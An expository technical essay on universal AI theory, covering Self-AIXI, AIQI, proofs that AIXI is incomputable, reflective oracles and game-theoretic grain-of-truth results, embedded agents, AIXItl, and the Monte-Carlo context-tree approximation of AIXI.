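An agent can enumerate worlds without averaging over them. *On the Possibility of Learning in Reactive Environments with Arbitrary Dependence* (2008) describes a procedure that acts on one candidate world at a time:

1. Take the next environment on a list and find the policy that achieves its best long-run average reward.
2. Follow this policy until the average reward is close to what the environment promises, or until the history is much less probable under this environment than under the mixture of all of them.
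3. Move on to the next environment and halve both tolerances.

For the tenth environment, "close" means within 1/1,024, and "much less probable" means by a factor of more than 1,024. Eventually, either the policy's average reward comes close to what it would be in the candidate environment, or the evidence makes the candidate much less probable. The list contains every environment infinitely often, so the procedure keeps returning to the true one, and each time the average reward gets closer to the best possible, though it may drop in between. The proof also requires that the agent can still reach the best average, whatever it has done before, which rules out q3.

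*Defensive Universal Learning with Experts* starts from policies instead and, unlike a Levin search, needs no threshold. Its algorithm treats every program as an "expert" that recommends actions, and gives control to one selected expert at a time, for longer and longer periods. A longer period gives a good policy time to recover from the previous expert's actions. The algorithm is computable, and in the long run it does as well, in a certain sense, as any computable strategy. The proven rate of convergence after t steps is t^(-1/10), which can be improved to almost t^(-1/3). Ignoring constant factors, reducing the shortfall to 0.1 takes ten billion steps at the first rate and about a thousand at the second. Neither rate helps in q3, because no period of control is long enough to undo an R.

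### Self-AIXI

Two recent agents keep AIXI's way of learning, a weighted mixture of programs, but use it to predict something other than the world alone:

| Agent | What its programs predict | How it values an action |
|---|---|---|
| AIXI | Percepts | Plans the best continuation in the mixture of worlds |
| Self-AIXI | Percepts and its own actions | Predicts how it will act afterwards |
| AIQI | Its own future reward | Reads the value off the prediction |

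AIXI plans from scratch after every percept, which *Self-Predictive Universal AI* (Catt, Grau Moya and colleagues, 2023) describes as wasteful. The paper's agent, Self-AIXI, stores the results of its earlier decisions in a model of its own behaviour. Besides the mixture of environments, ξ, it has a mixture of policies, ζ. After each action, it multiplies each policy's weight by the probability that policy gave to the action, then rescales the weights. If "always L" and "press either button at random" start with equal weights, each L doubles the first policy's weight relative to the second's, so after ten in a row the first is 1,024 times as likely. These weights are the agent's degrees of belief about which policy it is following, unlike the weights in a policy search.

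For each possible action, Self-AIXI estimates the total reward it would get by taking that action now and then behaving as ζ predicts. It takes the action with the highest estimate, so it optimizes only the present choice.

Suppose Self-AIXI faces the three worlds with the original weights. It has no evidence about its own behavior yet, so it expects to press L or R at random in the second and third cycles. If it starts with L, its expected reward is 2 in q1, 1 in q2 and 1.75 in q3. If it starts with R, it expects 1, 2 and 0. Weighting these figures and dividing by 7/16 gives 1.68 for L and 1.14 for R, compared with 2.71 and 2.0 for AIXI. Both agents choose L, but Self-AIXI expects less reward because it expects to play badly later. In a longer life, it would observe itself choosing well, ζ would come to predict better play, and each new choice would improve on a better predicted policy.

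*Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) suggests that people arguably plan this way too, since they make plans without knowing which strategy they will end up following.

Catt and colleagues prove, under two strong assumptions, that the expected difference in value between Self-AIXI and AIXI goes to zero. One assumption is that the class of policies in ζ contains Self-AIXI's own policy, which depends on ζ. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* shows how to satisfy this assumption with a reflective oracle, an idealized device that answers questions about programs that may themselves consult it.

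The other assumption concerns situations that Self-AIXI rarely meets. Optimizing one action at a time can lead to an optimal policy, because if no single change of action would improve a policy after any possible history, no combination of changes would either. But Self-AIXI learns to predict itself only along the histories it experiences. An action may look bad because Self-AIXI wrongly expects to handle the consequences badly, and it won't discover the mistake if it never takes the action.

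The proof handles this by assuming that the agent is "sensible off-policy". The agent's shortfall is the best possible value minus the value of its own policy. The assumption requires that, on average, the shortfall after the worst action is less than 1/γ times the shortfall after the agent's own action, where γ is the discount factor. With γ = 0.99, the first shortfall can be only about 1% larger than the second. Catt and colleagues conjecture that Self-AIXI meets this condition outside a few exotic classes of environments. That seems optimistic for such a narrow margin, and *A Model-Free Universal AI*, citing Cole Wyeth, calls the assumptions in the proof unjustified. It repairs the argument by making Self-AIXI choose an action at random with a small probability τ. The modified agent provably ends up within ε of the best possible value, where ε depends on τ. It no longer needs to be sensible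 off-policy, but its own policy must still be in the class.

In a small experiment, Catt and colleagues compared computable approximations of AIXI and Self-AIXI in five environments. Self-AIXI's did better in three and equally well in the other two. They also see a safety advantage in a self-model that people can examine separately from the model of the world, but concede that this advantage disappears if the self-model is a black box. A drawback of the separation, as *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* points out, is that Self-AIXI doesn't model itself as part of its environment.

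### AIQI

Self-AIXI no longer plans, but it still needs a model of the world. In February 2026, Yegon Kim and Juho Lee removed the model as well in *A Model-Free Universal AI*. Their agent, Universal AI with Q-Induction (AIQI), predicts how much reward will follow each action, a quantity usually written as Q. AIQI is the first agent without an explicit world model to be proved near-optimal in such general environments.

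The quantity it predicts is the return, which is the discounted reward over the next H cycles, scaled to lie between 0 and 1 and rounded down to a multiple of 1/M. With γ = 1/2, H = 3 and M = 10, rewards of 1, 1 and 0 give 1/2 × (1 + 1/2 + 0) = 0.75, which becomes 0.7. In cycle t, AIQI proceeds as follows:

1. Go back through the history in jumps of N cycles, and next to the action in each of those cycles write down the return that followed it.
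2. For each action available now, use a weighted mixture of programs to predict the probability of every possible return, and calculate the average. Programs that predicted the earlier returns well have more weight.
3. With probability 1 - τ, take the action with the highest average. Otherwise, choose among all the actions at random.
4. Observe the percept, add it to the history and go on to the next cycle.

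The jumps are necessary because the agent has to wait for returns. With H = 3, the return for cycle 12 depends on the rewards in cycles 12, 13 and 14, so it isn't available when the agent chooses its action in cycle 13. With N = 4, the agent in cycle 13 uses the returns for cycles 1, 5 and 9, the last of which was complete after cycle 11. In cycle 14 it uses those for cycles 2, 6 and 10. AIQI therefore keeps N separate mixtures and uses them in turn.

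AIQI learns directly from the rewards its actions bring, as a policy search does, and weighs all its programs together, as AIXI does. It has no explicit model of the world, but a program in one of its mixtures could simulate the world to predict the return.

#### What the theorem guarantees

For any ε above zero, AIQI can be configured so that, in every environment in the class, its value eventually stays within ε of the best possible value with probability 1. With γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.1, it is enough for AIQI to look H = 66 cycles ahead, distinguish M = 1,000 levels of return, use N = 104 mixtures and explore with probability τ = 0.001.

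AIXI has no such guarantee, because Lattimore and Hutter's result about deterministic policies rules it out for any ε below 1/4. That result does not apply to AIQI because AIQI never stops exploring at random. Kim and Lee derive from the same theorem that AIQI's expected future reward in the mixture ξ, the quantity AIXI maximizes, also comes within ε of AIXI's, given the history AIQI has reached.

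Exploration also replaces the off-policy assumption used in the proof for Self-AIXI. With two actions and τ = 0.001, AIQI takes each action with a probability of at least 0.0005, so it has some chance of carrying out any short series of actions. Predictions that are accurate enough on average must therefore be accurate for those series too. Kim and Lee then bound AIQI's total shortfall by adding up the loss from each choice over the next N - H + 1 cycles, plus a small remainder for later cycles.

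The theorem gives no useful indication of how long this takes. With the settings above, each series is 39 actions long, and the chance of a particular series may be as low as 0.0005^39. The argument as written applies only once the prediction error has fallen to roughly 10^-129. AIQI may do well much earlier, but the proof doesn't show it.

The theorem also requires the mixtures to contain a correct predictor of AIQI's returns. These returns depend on AIQI's own behaviour, so the agent faces the same self-reference problem as Self-AIXI. The discount weights must also fall at least about as fast as under geometric discounting, which excludes a weight of 1/t² for cycle t.

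Constant exploration is dangerous in a world like q3. If that world never ended, AIQI might learn to prefer L, but with τ = 0.001 it would still press R by chance about once in 2,000 cycles, and the first press would end all reward. The theorem would still hold, because no policy could do better after that.

#### Learning from someone else's record

AIQI lacks one of AIXI's strengths. Suppose an agent must learn to act well by watching another policy act. The agent's policy is self-optimizing if, in every environment in a given class, its value approaches the best possible as the record of what it has watched grows. Hutter proved in 2002 that if any policy is self-optimizing for a given class and a given watched policy, AIXI is too. Kim and Lee prove that this is not true of AIQI.

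Their counterexample is a task with short episodes. In a version with three presses per episode, pressing button 1 every time earns 1, starting with button 1 and then pressing anything else earns 0, and starting with any other button earns 0.2. When the recorded policy starts with button 1, it presses it all three times in only one episode in ten. Starting with button 1 therefore earns an average of 0.1 in the record, while starting with another button earns 0.2.

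AIQI learns these averages correctly and starts with another button, unless it happens to explore. It estimates the value of button 1 as if the clumsy policy would make the remaining presses. If AIQI took over, it would need enough experience of its own to outweigh the record. AIXI uses the record only to learn how the environment responds and then calculates what it could earn with its own future actions. In this task, once it knows the rules, it presses button 1 three times and earns 1.

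## Why no program can compute AIXI

AIXI can recognize a trap without entering it because it adds up the results of every possible world program. No computer can finish that sum, even with unlimited time and memory. There are three separate obstacles: programs that may never respond, exact ties between actions, and futures that never end.

### Slow programs, ties and endless futures

The example with three worlds was easy to calculate because each program gave its rewards immediately. Suppose instead that program q3 runs for a very long time before it produces its first reward, and that R's reward in q2 is 3 instead of 1. With results from q1 and q2 only, starting with L is worth 1.5 and starting with R is worth 1.625, so R looks better. When q3 responds, it adds 3/16 to the value of L and nothing to the value of R, so L becomes the better choice, at 1.6875 against 1.625. But if q3 never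 responded, R would remain the right choice. No general method can determine whether a program like q3 will ever respond, because such a method would solve the halting problem.

Each of these totals can only grow as more programs respond, which is why one can approximate the prior from below. But AIXI has to compare two growing totals, and which one is larger can change at any time. Leike and Hutter (2017) point out in *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and AIXI* that prediction has a similar problem. The probability of the next symbol is one growing total divided by another, so its estimate can fall as well as rise.

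Ties are a separate difficulty. If R's reward in q2 is exactly 3.5, both openings are worth 1.8125 and AIXI may choose either. If one action were better, even by a billionth, estimates would always rank it higher once they were accurate enough. With an exact tie, the higher-ranked action may keep changing forever, and the estimates at any point can't distinguish a tie from a difference too small to detect yet.

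An infinite future makes AIXI hard to compute because some programs stop producing percepts. Hutter's 2005 definition of value for an infinite future counts a reward only if the program that produces it goes on producing percepts forever, which no finite period of observation can establish. The length of the future is not itself an obstacle if later rewards count for less. With a discount factor of 0.99, rewards more than 1,000 cycles away make up less than 0.005% of the total weight, so one can ignore them.

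### An environment that rewards disobedience

In 2015, Leike and Hutter proved that AIXI is incomputable on every reference machine. They assume that a program for AIXI exists and derive a contradiction:

1. Suppose that a program computes AIXI's policy.
2. Use it to write an environment program, μ. In each cycle, μ runs the AIXI program on the history so far and compares the result with the agent's actual action. As long as the two match, μ gives a reward of 0. After the first mismatch, it gives a reward of 1 in every cycle forever.
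3. Since μ is a program, it has some positive weight w in AIXI's mixture.
4. Let AIXI act in μ. It always follows its own policy, so it always receives 0. These rewards never contradict μ, so μ's share of the mixture never falls below w.
5. AIXI learns to predict the value of its own policy, which is 0 in μ. Its estimate therefore falls below w at some point.
6. If μ is the real environment, deviating from the policy earns 1 in every later cycle. Since μ has a share of at least w, AIXI must value deviating at w or more.
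7. Deviating is now worth more than following AIXI's policy. But AIXI's policy is by definition the one with the highest value, so the program cannot exist.

If w is one in a million, for example, the contradiction appears once AIXI expects less than a millionth of the maximum reward from continuing as before. The real AIXI avoids the contradiction because no environment program can compute AIXI's actions.

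For every computable agent, there is an environment like μ in which the agent never earns any reward, although a single different action would bring the maximum reward from then on. The program that describes this environment is slightly longer than the agent's own.

The proof doesn't rule out a program that comes within a fixed distance ε of AIXI's value, because w may be smaller than ε. For this case, Leike and Hutter construct a reference machine that gives a large weight to a world that shows the agent a number n and then offers two buttons, L and R. L gives a reward of 1/2 in every cycle. R makes the world run program number n and gives a reward of 1 in every cycle after the program halts. If the program never halts, R gives no reward.

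On this machine, the values of the two buttons always differ by at least 1/8. An agent within 1/9 of the best value must therefore press R if program n halts and L if it doesn't. Running such an agent would solve the halting problem, so no ordinary program can implement it.

### Degrees of incomputability

Some incomputable problems are harder than others. The arithmetical hierarchy ranks them by how much help a program would need from an oracle, an imaginary device that answers questions no program can answer, such as whether a given program halts.

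| Level | Example | What would solve it |
|---|---|---|
| Δ1, computable | Is a given number prime? | An ordinary program |
| Δ2, limit computable | How long is the shortest program that prints a given string? | An ordinary program whose answers eventually settle |
| Δ3 | Given two programs, does the first print forever while the second prints only finitely many symbols? | The same, with an oracle for the halting problem |
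| Δ4 | Given two programs, does some input make the first print forever, while no input does this to the second? | The same, with an oracle that also covers programs that use the first oracle |

To find the length of the shortest program for a string, one can run all programs side by side and record the length of the shortest one that has printed the string and halted so far. This length drops a few times and then stays at the right value, though nobody can tell when it has stopped dropping. At the third level, an oracle for the halting problem can determine whether a program will print one more symbol. To learn whether it prints forever, one would have to query the oracle again after every symbol. One can start by guessing that it does and change the answer if the oracle ever returns "no".

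Leike and Hutter place the versions of AIXI as follows:

| Agent | Exactly optimal | ε-optimal |
|---|---|---|
| Knows its environment, which never stops producing percepts | Δ2 | Δ1 |
| AIXI, recursive value, finite lifetime or discounting | Δ3 | Δ2 |
| AIXI, iterative value, finite lifetime | Δ3 | Δ2 |
| AIXI, iterative value, discounting over an infinite future | Δ4 | Δ3 |

The iterative value is the one that counts only rewards from worlds that last. The recursive value counts every reward when it arrives.

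An agent that knows its environment and only has to be ε-optimal is computable. Each of the three obstacles adds one level: replacing the known environment with a mixture of all programs, requiring an exact choice when actions may be tied, and using the iterative value over an infinite future.

These levels are upper limits, and the proofs that AIXI is this hard are less complete. For some reference machines, the ε-optimal agent in the last row is provably not limit computable. For exact AIXI with the recursive value, Leike and Hutter prove only that it is at least as hard as the halting problem on some machines, so it could turn out to be limit computable. The answer depends largely on how often ties occur. If AIXI met only finitely many, a program could store the right choices in a list. For the iterative version, they leave open whether some reference machine produces infinitely many ties.

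For finite lifetimes, Leike and Hutter rule out a program that takes any lifetime as input and returns the best policy for it. The best policy for any single lifetime, such as 100 cycles, is still computable in a trivial sense, because it is a finite lookup table and some program prints it.

### Counting rewards as they arrive

Suppose action L gives a reward of 1, after which the world stops producing percepts. Action R gives a reward of 0.01, and the world continues forever without any further reward. An agent that maximizes reward should choose L. But the iterative value of L is zero because its percepts stop, so an agent that maximizes iterative value chooses R. Leike and Hutter use a similar example to show that maximizing iterative value is not the same as maximizing expected reward.

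The one-line formula for AIXI uses the iterative value, because its final sum includes only programs that print every percept up to cycle m. (Expectimax can calculate both values, so this difference is unrelated to the one between AIXI's iterative and functional forms.) The recursive value multiplies each reward by the probability that the world lasts until that reward arrives. In the example, this makes L worth 1 and R worth 0.01 before normalization. If every world in the mixture were certain to continue forever, the two definitions would agree.

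The recursive value is also easier to approximate. AIXI calculates the value of an action by dividing the weighted reward in all futures that fit the history by the weight of the history. Under the recursive definition, both numbers can only grow as the world programs run. No reward is negative, and a reward never has to be removed once it is added. Both numbers converge, so their ratio does too. Under the iterative definition, a reward must be removed if its world later stops, and this can never be ruled out.

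Ties are still a problem, but a near-optimal agent can avoid it by ignoring small differences, for example by keeping its provisional choice until another action leads by more than a small margin. Once the estimates are accurate enough, each switch improves the true value by at least a fixed amount, so the switching must end. An ε-optimal version of AIXI with the recursive value is therefore limit computable. The tolerance can also shrink over the agent's life, at any computable rate, so that the agent's value approaches AIXI's.

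This result gives someone who wants to build an agent an anytime algorithm, which they can stop at any point to take its current answer. If the algorithm has run for long enough, that answer is close to the right one, but nothing indicates how long is enough or how large the error might be.

An agent has more to lose from stopping early than a predictor does. In the example with the slow q3 and a reward of 3 for R in q2, a builder who stops the calculation before q3 responds gets the answer R. If q3 is the real environment, pressing R ends all reward, and the corrected answer comes too late. (The real environment may respond immediately, even if the program that describes it takes years to run.)

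Policy enumeration doesn't have this problem, because Levin search stops at the first candidate that passes a check, and an ordinary computer can carry out that check. Programs that are still running can't invalidate that candidate. The search would become incomputable if it had to return the shortest acceptable policy, because a shorter program that was still running might later succeed.

### Does an ideal have to be computable?

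Hutter considers a precise definition of intelligence to be progress even if nobody can implement it. Leike and Hutter illustrate this by imagining unlimited computing power. One could then solve chess by examining every possible game, but it is much less clear what one should compute to drive a car or babysit a nephew. AIXI is a proposed answer for these problems too.

Leike and Hutter argue that even a precise model of a perfect agent is useless for practical research if an ordinary computer can't at least approximate it, so the model must be at least limit computable. The ε-optimal AIXI with the recursive value meets this requirement. So does their version of BayesExp, an agent that adds periods of exploration to Bayes-optimal behaviour. They replace its exactly optimal policies with near-optimal ones and prove that its average shortfall still goes to zero, as long as the agent's horizon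 grows slowly enough. This makes the agent optimal in a sense that doesn't depend on a prior.

Others object that even if AIXI were computable, it would still require exponential computation, so an approximation would still be an enormous brute-force search. This seems right about practice, and it shows how little limit computability guarantees, since an algorithm can meet that standard and still take longer than the age of the universe to give a useful answer. But the same objection applies to solving chess by examining every game, which is computable and completely impractical yet still defines perfect play.

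The contradiction in Leike and Hutter's proof comes from assuming that a program computes AIXI. One can reason consistently about AIXI without that assumption, just as one can about Kolmogorov complexity. *responses to all criticisms of aixi*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, defends AIXI as a "limit point" for agents with bounded resources. A commenter there seems mistaken in replying that incomputability is a bigger problem than the essay allows because it puts a contradiction into every proof about AIXI. The commenter is right, however, that a theorem about AIXI doesn't automatically hold for a program that approximates it, so each approximation needs its own proof.

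Nate Soares, an AI alignment researcher, has argued that AIXI could not negotiate properly with someone who can read its code, because it has no concept of an environment with direct access to that code. The essay replies that AIXI has no code to read, because no program can compute it. Soares's argument mostly concerns AIXItl, the computable variant, and a different approximation might behave differently. The essay suggests one that can choose some of its own computations and observe their results, much as people can to some extent direct their attention.

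### Worlds that contain another AIXI

Incomputability also limits what AIXI can model. Its mixture contains only worlds that a program can produce, and no program can produce AIXI's actions, so a world with a second AIXI in it is missing from the mixture. The theorems about AIXI's predictions assume that the mixture includes the real environment, so they don't apply when two AIXIs interact. Each might still predict the other fairly well, but nothing guarantees it.

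Game theorists met the same difficulty before AIXI existed. In 1993, Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer studied players who repeat a known game forever and update their beliefs about one another. They proved that the players' behaviour comes close to a Nash equilibrium, in which no player can gain by changing strategy alone. The proof requires each player's initial beliefs to contain a "grain of truth", which means they assign positive probability to what the others will actually do.

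This condition is hard to meet, because a player's best strategy depends on its beliefs about the others, and their best strategies depend on their beliefs about it. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* explains why one can't simply add a missing strategy. Suppose player 1's best strategy is missing from the strategies that player 2 considers possible. Adding it changes player 2's beliefs, which may change player 2's best strategy to one that player 1 has not considered. Adding that one may change player 1's best strategy again, and so on. The set of strategies has to already contain the best responses to beliefs about that same set.

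Small sets with this property are easy to find. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by defecting in any single round, but both do better if both cooperate. One such set contains the strategies that cooperate until a chosen round, or until another player defects, and then defect forever. A player who is nearly certain that the other will start defecting in round 100 may do best with the strategy that starts in round 99, which is also in the set. But the set is tiny and the players know the game in advance. It took 22 years to find a large set, and in the meantime several theorems suggested that none existed.

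### Reflective oracles

The solution uses the reflective oracle, which Benya Fallenstein and colleagues introduced in 2015. Given a program, an input and a number p, the oracle answers whether the program will produce a certain output with a probability greater than p. The program may consult the same oracle while it runs. The oracle answers yes if the probability is greater than p and no if it is smaller, but may answer at random if it is exactly p.

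The random answers prevent paradoxes. A program could query the oracle about whether the program itself will print L with probability above 1/2, then print R if the answer is yes and L if it is no. An oracle that always gave the same answer would be wrong. A reflective oracle answers yes half the time, so the program prints L with probability exactly 1/2, where either answer is allowed.

A reflective oracle also deals with programs that never respond and with ties. If a program may run forever without printing anything, the oracle assigns the missing probability to the possible outputs, so that the total is always 1. To choose between L and R, an agent can construct a program that prints L with the probability

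(value of L - value of R + 1) / 2

and ask whether this exceeds 1/2. If L is worth 0.7 and R is worth 0.5, the probability is 0.6, so the oracle answers yes and the agent plays L. If the two values are equal, the probability is exactly 1/2. The oracle may then give either answer, and either action is optimal.

A program with access to the oracle can therefore follow an exactly optimal policy in any world that such programs describe. The agent now belongs to the class of things it can predict. The environment μ, which gave AIXI low reward for following its own policy, no longer produces a contradiction. The oracle may give μ's copy of the agent a different random answer from the one it gives the agent, so μ can't reliably predict what the agent will do.

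In 2016, Leike, Jessica Taylor and Fallenstein proved that some reflective oracles are limit computable. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, by Wyeth, Hutter, Leike and Taylor, extends this work by constructing a class that contains every computable strategy and the best responses to beliefs about the class. The class satisfies Kalai and Lehrer's condition for known, repeated games, a result the 2016 paper had not fully proved.

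One example is matching pennies, in which two players each show one side of a coin. The first wins if the sides match, and the second wins if they differ. Any predictable player loses, so in equilibrium both choose at random. Wyeth and colleagues show that Bayesian players come close to this equilibrium if they share a reflective oracle. An agent that maximizes expected reward never needs to randomize, but when both sides of the coin have exactly the same value, the oracle's random answers decide which side it shows.

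This is also how the construction avoids the earlier impossibility theorems. John Nachbar's theorems, for example, assume that every random strategy in the set has a deterministic counterpart, also in the set, that always takes an action the random strategy would take with at least some fixed probability. The new class contains random strategies with no such counterpart.

Kalai and Lehrer's players know the rules of their game, but Wyeth and colleagues also cover players who don't know the rules or even that other players exist. These players use Thompson sampling, because Bayes-optimal agents may explore too little. In any computable game, the probability that a given player is within ε of its best response then approaches 1. The strategies are limit computable, so a program can approximate them, but again there is no way to compute how close the approximation is.

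The main weakness of the theory is that all players must consult the same oracle. Different reflective oracles can disagree about ties and about programs that never respond. Wyeth and colleagues find a shared oracle hard to justify for people in general, but suggest that it may be more reasonable for members of a common culture or for parts of a single mind. The assumption is also natural for an agent that predicts only its own behaviour, as Self-AIXI does. They use the oracle to construct a version of Self-AIXI whose class of policies includes its own policy.

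### Agents inside the world they predict

An agent with a reflective oracle can predict equally powerful agents, but it may still treat itself as separate from the world. AIXI does this by design, since its world programs receive its actions as input and don't have to model how those actions are produced. This leads to the "anvil problem": a direct approximation of AIXI might drop an anvil on its own computer because it doesn't consider that the computer might be producing its actions. *responses to all criticisms of aixi* accepts that the separation is unrealistic but says a small modification should be enough. People survived for thousands of years while believing that their minds were separate from their bodies, and pain helped keep them from harming themselves.

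In November 2025, Alexander Meulemans and colleagues at Google proposed a more thorough change in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*. Their agent predicts a single sequence containing both its percepts and its actions. Each program in its mixture describes a whole universe, including the agent. The agent's actions can therefore be evidence about the rest of the universe, especially about other agents that resemble it.

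This can change the agent's decision when it plays the prisoner's dilemma against an identical copy of itself. Suppose each player earns 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector earns 3 and a lone cooperator earns 0. An agent that treats the copy's choice as independent of its own will defect, since this earns 1 more whatever the copy does. But if the agent believes there is a 90% probability that the copy will make the same choice as it does, cooperating is worth 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 and defecting is worth 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 3 = 1.2, so it cooperates. With these rewards, it cooperates whenever the probability is above 75%.

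Philosophers call this way of choosing evidential decision theory. The more orthodox causal decision theory rejects it because the agent's choice doesn't cause the copy's choice. Meulemans and colleagues argue that the evidential reasoning follows from a preference for simple explanations. A program for a universe with two similar agents can use much of the same code for both, so it is shorter and starts with a higher weight than a program for a universe with two unrelated agents.

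The agent still needs a mixture that includes universes containing agents like itself. Meulemans and colleagues show that reflective oracles can provide one, but they dislike that these oracles assign arbitrary outputs to programs that never produce one. They therefore construct an alternative, the reflective universal inductor, which answers queries about the mixture's own predictions, such as whether the next bit will be 1 with a probability above p. The mixture averages over programs that can make such queries, so the answers and the mixture depend on each other. They prove that a consistent set of answers exists, and their construction doesn't need to assign outputs to programs that never produce one.

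The inductor has its own limitations. All agents that use it must share the same prior, whereas agents with a reflective oracle can have different ones. For each bit of output, a program must also set a limit on the number of queries before it makes the first one. The agent can therefore plan only a fixed number of cycles ahead.

That number can increase over time, which solves a problem left over from Self-AIXI. The Self-AIXI proof assumes that the agent is sensible off-policy, and Meulemans and colleagues show that this assumption fails for universal mixtures. Agents that plan further ahead and more accurately over time don't need the assumption. Under some conditions on their beliefs, they eventually come close to an equilibrium in which each agent responds almost optimally to its beliefs about the others and about its resemblance to them.

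## How to build a version of AIXI that runs

A working agent has to choose each action in a limited time, so it can't wait for every program in AIXI's mixture to respond. The simplest remedy is to consider only world programs of at most l bits that respond within t steps, and to leave expectimax as it is. Hutter calculated that each action would then take about t × 2^l steps, multiplied by the number of possible futures, which grows exponentially with the horizon. In chess, this agent would be at least as good as any player that examines every continuation by brute force in t steps, but such a player can look only a few moves ahead and plays very badly.

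### AIXItl

Hutter's computable variant, AIXItl, limits the policies instead of the worlds. In each cycle it runs every policy program of at most l bits for at most t steps, then takes the action that the best one outputs. This turns AIXI into an explicit enumeration of policies, but it compares them by calculation instead of by trying them out.

No program can compute a policy's value in the mixture ξ, so AIXItl requires each policy program to output an estimate of its own future reward along with its action. Since a bad program could output a huge estimate, AIXItl admits only programs with a proof that their estimates never exceed their true value.

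Such programs exist because the total weighted reward can only grow as more world programs respond. A program can run the world programs for a fixed number of steps and output the total so far, which never exceeds the true value and gets closer to it with more steps.

AIXItl works as follows:

1. Before the first cycle, go through every string of a chosen length, l_P bits, and check whether it is a valid proof that some program never overestimates its value. Keep the programs that have such a proof.
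2. Discard all programs longer than l bits.
3. In each cycle, run every remaining program on the history for at most t steps. If a program doesn't finish in time, set its estimate to 0 and its action to an arbitrary one.
4. Take the action of the program with the highest estimate.
5. Observe the percept, add it to the history and return to step 3.

Hutter proved that, after every possible history, AIXItl's estimate is at least as high as that of any program that meets the limits l and t and has a proof within the limit l_P. If such a program could outperform people at every task and its estimates were correspondingly high, AIXItl would outperform people too, without anyone having to discover the program. AIXItl's own code is short because it contains only the three limits and a fixed routine.

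This method takes a huge amount of computing time. At l = 100, the factor 2^l is about 1.3 × 10^30. If t is a million, a computer that performs 10^18 steps per second would need about 40 billion years to choose one action. The set-up usually takes even longer, because checking all the proofs takes about l_P² × 2^l_P steps, and a proof about a program is normally much longer than the program. With proofs of 1,000 bits, the set-up takes about 10^307 steps, however small l is.

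Even with enough time, AIXItl can overlook a good policy whose estimate is too low. In the example with three worlds, the best policy that starts with L has a weighted sum of 1.1875, and the best that starts with R has 0.875. Suppose programs that start with L run out of time before calculating their reward in q1. The highest estimate they can give is then 0.25 from q2 plus 0.1875 from q3, or 0.4375. If a program that starts with R can calculate its full 0.875, AIXItl plays R, which ends all reward if q3 is the real world.

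Hutter doubted that a sufficiently complex policy could find good actions without evaluating them in some way, but he conceded that this evaluation might not give a good estimate of value in ξ. A program's estimates may also be accurate even though the proof of their validity is longer than l_P bits or doesn't exist. Both objections seem serious in practice. Trained neural networks often act well, but nobody has proofs of this kind for them.

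A third weakness is that AIXItl may follow a different program in each cycle. One program may steer a chess game into a position that suits its own style, and another with a higher estimate may then take over. Each program must be able to continue from positions that others created. Hutter expected little trouble when a task consists of separate episodes, since a better player can take over between games.

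Codebreaking shows how AIXItl's time limit separates it from AIXI. A program that breaks a public-key cipher can be very short, because it can try every possible factor of the key. The task is easy for AIXI, which ignores running time. AIXItl benefits from such a program only if the program finds the factors within AIXItl's time limit. In theory, a long enough set-up could find the factors once and for all, but no practical set-up would be long enough.

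### A factor of 5 and an enormous constant

AIXItl's action is a well-defined function of the history, so in theory one can speed up its calculation with a general method for well-defined problems. Hutter published one in 2002, the alternative to Levin search that the section on policy enumeration mentioned. It starts with any correct program or precise specification, however slow, and divides the computer's time among three processes:

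- The first gets 10% of the time and goes through all possible proofs. When a proof shows that some program solves the problem within a certain time limit, the process adds the program and the formula for its limit to a list.
- The second also gets 10%. It calculates the limits on the list for the current input, giving more time to shorter programs and formulas, and records which program has the lowest limit so far.
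- The third gets 80% and runs the program with the lowest known limit for 1 step, then for 2, 4, 8 and so on. Each run uses the best program known at that moment, and the method stops when a program finishes.

The doubling explains the factor of 5. Suppose the best program needs 1,024 steps, and a run succeeds only if the program finishes in fewer steps than the run allows. The run that allows 1,024 steps just fails, so the program finishes in the next run, which allows 2,048. All the runs together take at most 4,095 steps. Since these runs take up 80% of the total, the whole calculation takes at most about 5,119 steps, or about five times 1,024.

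This leaves out the time needed to find the program. If the shortest proof has 1,000 bits, Hutter's formula adds a fixed term of more than 10^302 steps. It also adds the time needed to calculate the program's time limit, multiplied by 40 × 2^n, where n is the combined length of the program and the formula for its limit.

Matrix multiplication illustrates the strength and limits of Hutter's algorithm. The usual way to multiply two n × n matrices takes about 2n³ steps, and a known faster method takes a number of steps proportional to n^2.81. If an undiscovered method provably multiplied them in only n² log n steps, Hutter's algorithm would be at most about five times slower than that method on large enough matrices. Levin search couldn't match this, because it has to check every candidate answer, and checking would take too long. However, the matrices would have to be so large that the algorithm's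 fixed overhead no longer mattered, and no real matrix comes close.

Surprisingly, for large inputs, a long and ingenious program can't be much faster than a short one. Hutter's algorithm is short because it consists of only the problem's specification and a fixed routine, yet it eventually comes within a factor of about 5 of any program that has a proof of correctness and an easily calculated time limit. In theory, this method can remove the factor 2^l from AIXItl's running time, but it adds an even larger fixed amount of computation.

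### Context trees in place of the universal prior

Practical approximations of AIXI don't consider every program. *A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation* (Veness, Ng and colleagues, 2009) described the first version of AIXI that could run on an ordinary computer. Its agent, MC-AIXI-CTW, keeps the structure of AIXI's formula but uses a much smaller class of worlds and plans only approximately.

The agent writes its history as a string of bits and predicts each percept one bit at a time. Its models are called prediction suffix trees. Each tree specifies how many of the most recent bits matter in each situation. One tree ignores the past, for example, while another looks at the latest bit and, only if that bit is 0, at the one before. Each situation has its own record. After a zeros and b ones, the probability that the next bit is 1 is

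(b + 1/2) / (a + b + 1)

Three ones and no zeros therefore give 3.5/4 = 0.875.

As in the universal prior, simpler models get more weight. A tree whose description takes n bits has a weight of 2^-n. Five trees look back at most two bits. The tree that ignores the past has a weight of 1/2, and the other four have 1/8 each. The number of trees grows to 677 for a maximum depth of 4 and about 210 billion for a maximum depth of 6.

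Context tree weighting (CTW), a method from 1995, averages over all these trees without listing them. It stores the counts in a single large tree and calculates a probability for each node from the nodes below it:

P(node) = 1/2 × P(data if the tree ends here) + 1/2 × P(one branch) × P(other branch)

Every possible tree either ends at a given node or branches there, so this formula includes all of them. A new bit affects only the nodes on one path from root to leaf. With a depth of 96, the agent updates 97 nodes per bit, however long it has been running.

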